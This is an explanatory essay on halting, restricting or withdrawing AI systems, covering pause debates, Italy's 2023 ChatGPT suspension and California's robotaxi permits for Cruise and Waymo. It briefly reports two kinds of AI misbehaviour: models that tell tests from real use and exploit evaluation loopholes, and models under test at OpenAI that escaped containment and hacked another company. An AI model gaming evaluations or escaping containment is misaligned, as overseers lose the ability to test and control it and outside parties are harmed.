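# Securing AI Tools, Halting Their Deployment, and Whether AI Can Be Withdrawn

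## The dispute and its terms

Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers, write software, drive cars and edit photographs, and some of these systems do harm. When one does, the company that runs it and the regulator that oversees it have roughly three courses open. They can repair the system and leave it in use, they can restrict it by shutting out some users or functions, or they can stop it. Microsoft took the middle course in early 2023, when its new Bing chatbot behaved erratically: within days it capped the number of questions a user could ask in a row at five, as Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, recalled in Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*

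People disagree much more about the same choice when it applies to AI as a whole. Some hold that engineering standards and careful use can make the systems already in service safe enough. Others want companies to stop releasing AI systems, or to stop developing more powerful ones. Still others object that AI has spread too widely for anyone to take it back.

### Hosted models, open weights and the words for stopping

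Whether a company can stop a model depends on who holds the working copy. The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces through training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can quickly change it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot switch off those copies. Deployment means making a system available for use, whether to the public, to paying customers or to the developer's own staff, so a model may be deployed before any outsider has seen it.

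Halt is the general word for stopping deployment or development for any length of time. A suspension is a temporary halt of one named system or service. A pause is a developer's temporary halt of its own training or releases. A moratorium is a rule that halts a whole class of systems or activities, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met.

The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from product law. The European Union's AI Act defines both, in text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Withdrawal is any measure meant to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". Recall is any measure aiming at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than private, non-professional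 purposes. The EU amended the article in 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to achieve, so a provider that asks every business customer to delete a file has carried out a recall even if half of them keep it. Private users are not deployers, so a hobbyist's downloaded copy seems to fall outside the definition of recall. These points matter little for a hosted model, because turning off the one service both ends its availability and disables it for everyone who had it.

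### What best practices consist of

The engineering response to a harmful system is usually called best practices, meaning agreed measures such as testing before release, limits on who may use a system and what it may access, monitoring during use, and a plan for incidents. A safeguard is one such measure. Two general standards describe these practices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible for what), map (work out what the system is for and whom it could affect), measure (test for the risks and track them) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, assesses risks and effects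 on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The company can also hire an outside body to certify that it does all this.

Both are process standards, and neither sets an error rate or accident rate that a product has to beat. A certificate therefore shows a hospital that its supplier has a procedure for finding faults, but not how many patients the product will fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe such a case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its training inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed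 antibiotics for sepsis, which is information from after the event the tool was supposed to predict.

Even testing is becoming less reliable for the most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most risk management is still voluntary. Kolt (2024), who classes the American framework as "soft law", gives two reasons to doubt that voluntary measures will be enough: the leading developers are under heavy pressure to outpace one another, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

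### Who wants what

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that safety depends largely on how people deploy AI. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They call it "normal" technology, as they do electricity and the internet, and do not mean to belittle it. Their case depends on distinguishing AI methods (a new type of model) from applications (products built on it) and adoption (people and firms changing how they work). Methods can improve suddenly, but benefits and harms come mainly with deployment. Deployment is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration insist on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as reoffend or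 make an insurance claim, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

Narayanan and Kapoor also place the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, a fraud designed to get passwords, because the criminal part is in the attacker's other software. So the effective defences are mail filters, safer browsers and trained staff. They call their overall policy resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also think it would leave many applications dependent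 on a few models with the same flaws.

A year later they sharpened the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their economics but rejects their view of the risks. Thompson thinks AI's unforeseen capabilities justify extraordinary measures, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an intervention needs a stronger justification the more it rests on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They estimate that restrictions delay the wide availability of comparable capabilities by a few months at most. They concede that slow adoption by organisations, which protects hospitals and labour markets, does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have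 to wait for it. They also concede that the US government has done little of the resilience work they recommend. The second concession is more awkward, since measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and securing power grids offer no protection until they are funded.

Critics have found other limits. A law professor's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not apply to laws against harms generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the inference itself, since impacts may arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. The reply opposes slowing down defensive capabilities and does not end in a call to halt. Meanwhile, the word "tool" has become a slogan. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer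 Anthropic, complained about rival executives who repeat that AI should be just a tool but change nothing in their products, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Amodei belongs to a second camp, which would slow development without stopping it. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) proposes a system patterned on aviation. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build models at or near the highest level of capability so far, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international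 effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they wanted an "option to buy time". In September Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

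That was a change from January, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind discussed slowing down and named "geopolitical adversaries" as the reason they could not, according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. In July, between the two statements, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their containment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A little suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, remarks that a slower pace suits the firms already in front because it keeps challengers at bay. But the companies also have reasons to press on, including planned stock-market flotations, Chinese competition and a fear that an agreement to slow down would breach antitrust law, according to The Irish Times.

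The third camp wants a halt, though a narrower one than its opponents tend to suppose. Its founding document is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 that has since collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They stated that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and GPT-4 could stay in use. Developers were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and research was to turn to making existing systems safer and more accurate. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there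 is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing advocate of a halt, has drafted a similar treaty. According to TechCentral.ie, it would limit the computing power used in training, at a level that leaves today's applications alone. Some employees inside the laboratories now ask their executives for a pause as well.

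The camps are closer than their slogans suggest on how to handle a single misbehaving product. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that steals paperclips because its owner told it to fetch some quickly, and they assume the owner would shut it down and redesign it at once. Amodei would let a government reverse a release. The 2023 signatories wanted audited safety protocols, which are a form of best practices. The camps disagree about whole classes of systems and about systems that do not exist yet.

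### The irreversibility argument

The third claim, that AI cannot be taken back, bears on precisely those larger questions. Its proponents rarely set it out in full. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. AI has diffused: models, the methods for building them and the people who know how have spread across many companies and countries.
2. Nobody can collect or disable all the copies that others hold, and nobody can unpublish a method.
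3. AI therefore cannot be withdrawn.
4. A halt would bind only the people who obey it, while everyone else carried on.
5. Safe use is therefore the only option left, and effort should go into best practices.

The argument was in print within days of the 2023 letter. Developers have long since surpassed the model those early replies discussed, but the reasoning has changed little. Fast Company Middle East declared the genie out of the bottle and gave two pieces of evidence: OpenAI was already selling other developers access to GPT-4 and letting them connect plugins to ChatGPT, and much generative AI research was available as open-source models. Only the second supports step 2, because nobody can reach all the copies of an open-source model. OpenAI hosted GPT-4 and could have cut off all those developers in an afternoon, though withdrawing such a popular product would have lost it money and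 goodwill.

In the same article, Narayanan separately objected that the danger lay in the public apps and plugins, which a moratorium on training would not address. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, compared the letter to the Catholic Church in 1440 demanding six months without the printing press. About two weeks later, Shahid (2023) wrote in *The great AI debate* that halting progress might no longer be possible, and recommended adaptive regulation, auditing and industry-wide best practices. He warned that countries which paused would fall behind those which did not, and pointed to the US moratorium on human embryonic stem-cell research in the early 2000s, which in his account slowed treatments and drove researchers abroad. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the US government had limited federal funding for such research while privately funded work stayed legal.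 One country's restriction on its own grants is not much evidence about a general halt. The letter listed other technologies that society has held back, among them human cloning and changes to the human germline.

Even if steps 1 to 3 are true, the conclusion does not follow. Step 3 concerns existing systems, while the proposed kind of halt concerns future ones. It might be possible to prevent next year's training run even if nobody can retrieve last year's weights. Training frontier systems takes large numbers of advanced chips, which are harder to copy than code. The TechCentral.ie columnist notes that only a handful of companies make them and that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds a crucial machine for the most advanced kinds, though competitors could overtake it. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree about the bottleneck. They see nothing in AI comparable to the enriched uranium that made nuclear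 nonproliferation partly enforceable, and they expect rival states to match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, a halt could only delay new systems. But they allow that government testing before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, and the July 2026 letter also asked for time. Steps 1 to 3 do not address the factual questions of how long a delay would last and what anyone would do with it.

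Irreversibility is also a reason for caution before release. If a developer hosts a model and the release goes badly, the harm lasts until someone turns the service off, but if it publishes the weights, the harm can last as long as people find the model useful. A developer should therefore be surer before publishing weights than before hosting a model. Anyone who believes step 2 should want stricter checks on the next open release, yet oddly, people who hold that belief often advise the opposite. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention that nobody can control the further spread of open-weight models, which they give as others' reason for wanting to ban them.

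They answer that the risks of AI are hard to establish before deployment, which makes precaution a poor guide, and that restrictions deprive defenders of useful systems too. The Collingridge dilemma, which Amodei cites, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Those that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Neither dilemma favours the irreversibility argument. Both make the decision before release harder, but that decision still matters most when no later one can correct it. Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Fast Company Middle East at the time that being late is not the same as being too late. He compared the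 situation to climate change, where thirty years of delay have made action harder and the damage greater without making action pointless.

Much of this dispute can only be settled for particular systems, because "AI" covers both a chatbot on one company's servers and a file on a stranger's laptop. Who could stop the system: its provider, a regulator, a court, or nobody? What had others already copied by then, whether weights, methods or the idea? If the system stayed in use or came back, what did the new safeguards change in what it could do, and for whom? What did anyone measure before and after the fix, or is the company's announcement the only evidence of it?

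## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users from ChatGPT, which was then four months old, and restored access about four weeks later after making several changes. Stopping the service was technically simple because ChatGPT is a hosted system. People still disagree about what the suspension achieved and what harm it did.

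### The order and OpenAI's response

Ten days before the order, ChatGPT had suffered a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to the Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). The Garante's objections went well beyond the breach and rested on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to tell people how it uses their personal data and to have a legal basis for using it, such as their consent. According to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023), the two main grounds were that OpenAI had not notified the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The Garante also objected that some of what ChatGPT told users about people was false, and that OpenAI had no age filter, although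 it meant the service for people over 13. The Garante restated both of these complaints in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

The Garante's order was a provisional limit on data processing, not strictly a block on ChatGPT, as the jurist Vitalba Azzollini pointed out at the time in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* (2023). The distinction made little practical difference, since a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy and immediately offered to cooperate.

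The Garante's president signed the order alone, citing urgency. Benedetto (2023) quotes a message from an online discussion in which Carlo Blengino objected that the order did not explain what was so urgent. The full board ratified the order on 8 April.

By then the two sides were already negotiating. On 3 April, the first working day after the cut-off, OpenAI wrote that it was willing to meet the Garante. It spoke to the board by video two days later, then asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the Garante replied with nine conditions, set out in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the service could not return until it did. The other two had later deadlines. The table groups the conditions by the concern they addressed.

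| Concern | What OpenAI had to do | What this left open |
|---|---|---|
| People did not know OpenAI had used their data | Publish a notice for users and non-users, and show it to users before they sign up or return (by 30 April); run a campaign in the Italian mass media (by 15 May) | Whether non-users would hear of the notice, which depended on the campaign |
| No legal basis for training on personal data | For users' data, stop relying on a contract and rely on consent or legitimate interest; let users and non-users object (by 30 April) | Whether the bulk collection of non-users' data had been lawful |
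| False statements about people | Correct the data on request, or delete it where correction is technically impossible (by 30 April) | How often the model makes such statements |
| Children's access | Ask everyone's age on first access (by 30 April); submit a plan for age verification (by 31 May) and start carrying it out (by 30 September) | Children who type a false age, until verification works |
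| The data breach of 20 March | Nothing | The security of conversations and payment details |

The nine conditions dealt best with notice and the right to object. They were weakest on accuracy, because correcting false information about one person on request does not make a model more accurate about anyone else. None of them required OpenAI to meet a numerical target, such as an error rate or a share of under-age users turned away.

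ChatGPT was available in Italy again by 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI promised to make its privacy policy and existing opt-out form easier to find. It also promised a new form with which EU citizens could refuse the use of their personal data in training. The Garante had required OpenAI to provide tools only for people connecting from Italy, so OpenAI promised the new form to more people than the order required.

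### The fine and its annulment

The investigation continued after the service returned. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. According to the Tribunale di Roma's (2026) judgment on OpenAI's appeal, the Garante accused the company of failing to notify it of the March 2023 breach, identify a legal basis before it began training on personal data, inform people properly, set up age checks, and carry out the media campaign due in May 2023.

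The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later it annulled the decision because the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU is supervised for its cross-border processing by the authority of the country where it is established. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so every national authority could act against it. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin-regulated subsidiary as its European base. The Garante had sent Ireland the files on continuing violations, but argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. Following a 2019 opinion of the European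 Data Protection Board, it held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The Garante had made its decision almost nine months after the Irish authority's recognition.

The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress in comments reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Neither the annulment nor the fine proves whether the Garante's concerns were justified.

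The suspension was not at issue in the case. The court listed Article 66 of the GDPR among the exceptions to the one-stop shop. That article lets any national authority concerned take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. On this reading, an authority in Italy's position could still suspend a service in an emergency, but it would have to leave the fine to the Irish authority.

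### What happened to Italian programmers

Italy's sudden loss of ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that divides people roughly as an experiment would. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University studied it using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which logs every public action. They took the change in Italian activity after the cut-off and subtracted the change in comparison countries over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is the effect of the ban, provided that Italian activity would otherwise have followed the same trend as in those countries.

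The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered 1,786 users in Italy and 6,407 in Austria and France. Its abstract reports that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That often-repeated figure covers only releases, which are packaged, downloadable versions of a program, and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of them published a release, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. The standard error implies a fall of between roughly a tenth and nine tenths. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did developers without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three business days.

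A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), but that result weakened once the economists corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down, though they allow that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

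A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), contradicts this. It followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, counting new projects, saved code changes and proposals to merge code. It found 6.4% less of this activity in Italy during the ban. The fall was clearest in the first week and barely visible in the third, and activity returned to normal after the ban. Activity fell most among novices, by about 15%, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users gained. The two studies define experience differently, and *Beyond Code* counts actions while Kreitmeir and Raschky measure whether a user did anything on a given day. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

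The best estimate is therefore that the ban caused a modest loss for as long as it lasted, though it is uncertain whether there was any loss in the first week. This estimate covers only public code. The GitHub data contain nothing about private company projects, or about translators, students or small firms that used ChatGPT for letters. They also do not measure the benefit of the safeguards, so they cannot show that the suspension did more harm than good. A four-week ban is also too short to show the effects of a permanent one, since people might find substitutes or might fall further behind.

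### How leaky the block was

To see whether people evaded the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky examined interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another country, and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. They used the pattern in other EU countries to estimate what Italy's figures would have been without the ban. Google's index of interest in VPNs rose 52 points above that estimate on 3 April and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, entry points that are harder for firewalls to recognise, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

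These figures show that Italians looked for a way around the block, and the quick fall in searches fits Kreitmeir and Raschky's view that many soon found one. But Google's index measures relative search interest, not the number of people searching, and the two researchers had no daily data on VPN use. They also note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. The share of Italian users who regained access to ChatGPT during April remains unknown.

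Evasion also makes the ban's effects harder to estimate, because if many Italian programmers kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the measured loss understates the loss a fully enforced ban would have caused. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people had a VPN yet. That is an odd choice, because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. The studies also disagree about which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both, which seems the more careful account. But Bonabi and colleagues leave out Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been running since February. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, also kept working in Italy throughout.

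Italians' use of VPNs to evade the block gives only limited support to the argument that AI cannot be withdrawn. The VPNs let them reach the same OpenAI servers as users in France, and would not have worked if OpenAI had switched ChatGPT off everywhere. Italy's experience is evidence that people can evade one country's block on a hosted service while the service runs elsewhere, but it offers little evidence about a worldwide halt by the provider.

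### Leverage or gesture

The timing of OpenAI's changes gives some support to the view that the suspension was effective leverage. In the 17 days after the Garante set its conditions, OpenAI made changes that it had not made in the four months since launch. It did less to meet the later deadlines. The charges behind the fine included its handling of the media campaign, which was due after ChatGPT had returned, and its lack of age checks. OpenAI apparently moved fastest while it was losing Italian users, which suggests that the Garante should have demanded more before it let the service back. OpenAI might still have published its notices and forms without the suspension, as other European authorities also opened proceedings over the same conduct.

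On balance, the suspension did little harm and worked as leverage over OpenAI, though mainly for securing notice and the right to object, which a company can provide by changing its website. The opposing view, that it was a harmful gesture which users evaded, is partly right. An age gate that accepts whatever a child types is largely symbolic, and the 2023 paper concluded that blocks like Italy's are often ineffective and disrupt work. But people who were back online within days lost little beyond the time it took to install a VPN. Evasion also did not remove the pressure on OpenAI, which asked for the order to be lifted in the same week that VPN searches surged.

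The suspension worked because OpenAI wanted to return. In January 2025 the Garante used the same power against the two Chinese firms behind the DeepSeek chatbot, which responded differently. On 28 January it asked them what personal data they collected, where they stored it and on what legal basis, and gave them 20 days to answer. Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025) describes a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy. The firms replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European rules did not apply to them, according to Security Affairs' *Italy's data protection authority Garante blocked the DeepSeek AI platform*. Two days after its request, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation. *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, by the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio, describes this order as definitive,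 whereas the one against OpenAI was provisional. A regulator can bargain only with a firm that accepts its authority, and must otherwise rely on enforcement.

DeepSeek also differs from ChatGPT in how its model is distributed. Datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* notes that the model is freely available to use and modify, and no order to either firm could change that. The Garante's questions concerned the chatbot on the web and in the app. Blocking the website or app cuts off the service DeepSeek runs, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still use the model without a VPN. A person who runs it at home sends no conversations to China, so downloaded copies hardly matter for that part of the Garante's concern. But any false or private information about people that the model retained from training is also in those copies, and a correction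 request to DeepSeek will not reach them.

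## California's robotaxi permits: Cruise suspended, Waymo allowed to continue

Italy's data protection authority had to act against a chatbot that people were already using, but California requires a company to get a permit before its driverless taxis may carry the public. The state can stop the service by suspending the permit. Two companies, Cruise and Waymo, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. Cruise, owned by General Motors (GM), lost its driverless permits that October, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street, and never got them back. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, still runs its service, although the state barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

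### Permits and the grounds for losing them

A company needs approval from two California agencies to run a paid robotaxi service. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may be on the road, and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means serving the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may charge passengers. According to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, an applicant must already hold a DMV deployment permit, and for driverless service must also submit a passenger safety plan. The first permit to charge for driverless rides limited Cruise to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 pm and 6 am and in good weather, according to TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE*.

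The California DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a robotaxi company must test for at least 50,000 miles across the conditions in which it plans to operate. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Once in service, it must send the DMV the crash reports it files with the federal road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Every quarter it must report its mileage and its immobilisations, when a car stopped in a traffic lane and a person had to retrieve it or drive it away. Before these rules, the DMV learned of immobilisations only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

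The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit on 30 days' notice if a company loses its insurance, submits misleading information, ignores a request for information, breaks the rules or poses an unreasonable risk. It can act at once if the company has misrepresented safety information or used functions it had not disclosed, or if its cars are an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend any vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving software. The company may request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime.

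Until 2026, suspension and revocation were the DMV's only formal sanctions. Besides Cruise, it had used them against only one company, Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider in 2021 after a rounding error shut down its driving software. The new rules add milder measures that let the DMV reduce a company's fleet or hours, exclude its cars from certain areas or types of road, or require a person on board.

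### San Francisco's objections

San Francisco issues neither permit, so its officials could only ask the state to go slower. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to sell rides throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about erratic driving and driverless cars blocking traffic for minutes to hours, often on downtown streets and public transport routes. It thought the calls captured only a fraction of the stops, because most were about incidents late at night, when few people were around to notice. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city wanted the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements before authorising expansion, but did not seek a permanent ban.

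The CPUC approved the expansion in August 2023, allowing Cruise to sell rides at any hour. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. Cruise then halved its fleet. The California State Assembly calls the cut voluntary, while The Robot Report writes that the DMV told Cruise to make it. Both could be fair, since the DMV's only formal alternative was to take the permit away.

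Later events supported the city's complaint about stalled cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

### Cruise's two failures

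At about 9.30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing at Fifth and Market Streets and fled. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car, which hit them and stopped, then moved off again with the pedestrian underneath and dragged them about 20 feet. The other driver had caused the accident, and a human in the Cruise car's position might also have hit the pedestrian. The Cruise car's technical fault was moving again after it had stopped.

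Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how its software responded after a collision. In American vehicle regulation, a "recall" is a formal programme to correct a safety defect. If the defect is in software, the company usually sends out an update without taking any cars off the road. A recall in this sense therefore involves much less than one under the EU's AI Act.

The second failure concerned disclosure. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but let it continue testing with a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites separate provisions for its findings that the cars were not safe for the public's operation and that Cruise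 had misrepresented safety information.

Either ground would have justified an immediate suspension. The failure of disclosure probably weighed more, though this is a guess because the DMV did not rank its reasons. In August, the DMV had settled for a smaller fleet after a series of incidents. Cruise could also fix a software fault with an update, but it could not restore the DMV's trust that way, and the DMV depended on footage that Cruise held.

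The 2026 rules only partly deal with this problem. They require each car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dispute with Cruise was about what its car did after the first impact. The DMV may demand other video, though it has to know there is something to ask for.

When Cruise lost the permits, it said its cars had been safer than a human benchmark in dense cities over more than 5 million miles, as quoted in Government Fleet. But *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that in San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed much more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. The comparison used only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo, so it gives a rough ranking at best.

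The DMV had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and set no time limit. But GM stopped funding Cruise in 2024, and in February 2025 the company announced that the passenger service would not return. GM still uses Cruise's technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars in which a human driver is responsible for the car.

### Waymo's crash record

The best argument for letting Waymo continue is that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company counts the crashes it has to report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and compares their rate with the rate of police-recorded crashes for passenger cars in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its own cars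 drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

| Outcome of the crash | Human benchmark, crashes per million miles | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
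|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, using the Waymo crash counts implied by the published figures (about 183, 80 and 3). The calculation leaves out uncertainty in the human rate, especially about how many human crashes go unreported, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

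The expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance. Over 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 crashes with a reported injury. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have 3.77 × 10 = 37.7, or 31 more.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies widely by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 compared with 169, and made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The counts don't account for fault, so they don't show how often another driver ran into a Waymo car or how often the Waymo car's own braking contributed.

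Waymo's own researchers did this analysis and most of the peer-reviewed work behind it, which is a reason to check the figures. Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculation, because the federal crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of cases it counted. The newest of the peer-reviewed studies, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The 2026 paper compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars without using mileage. Its results fit Waymo's pattern, but a mix of crash types can't show a crash rate.

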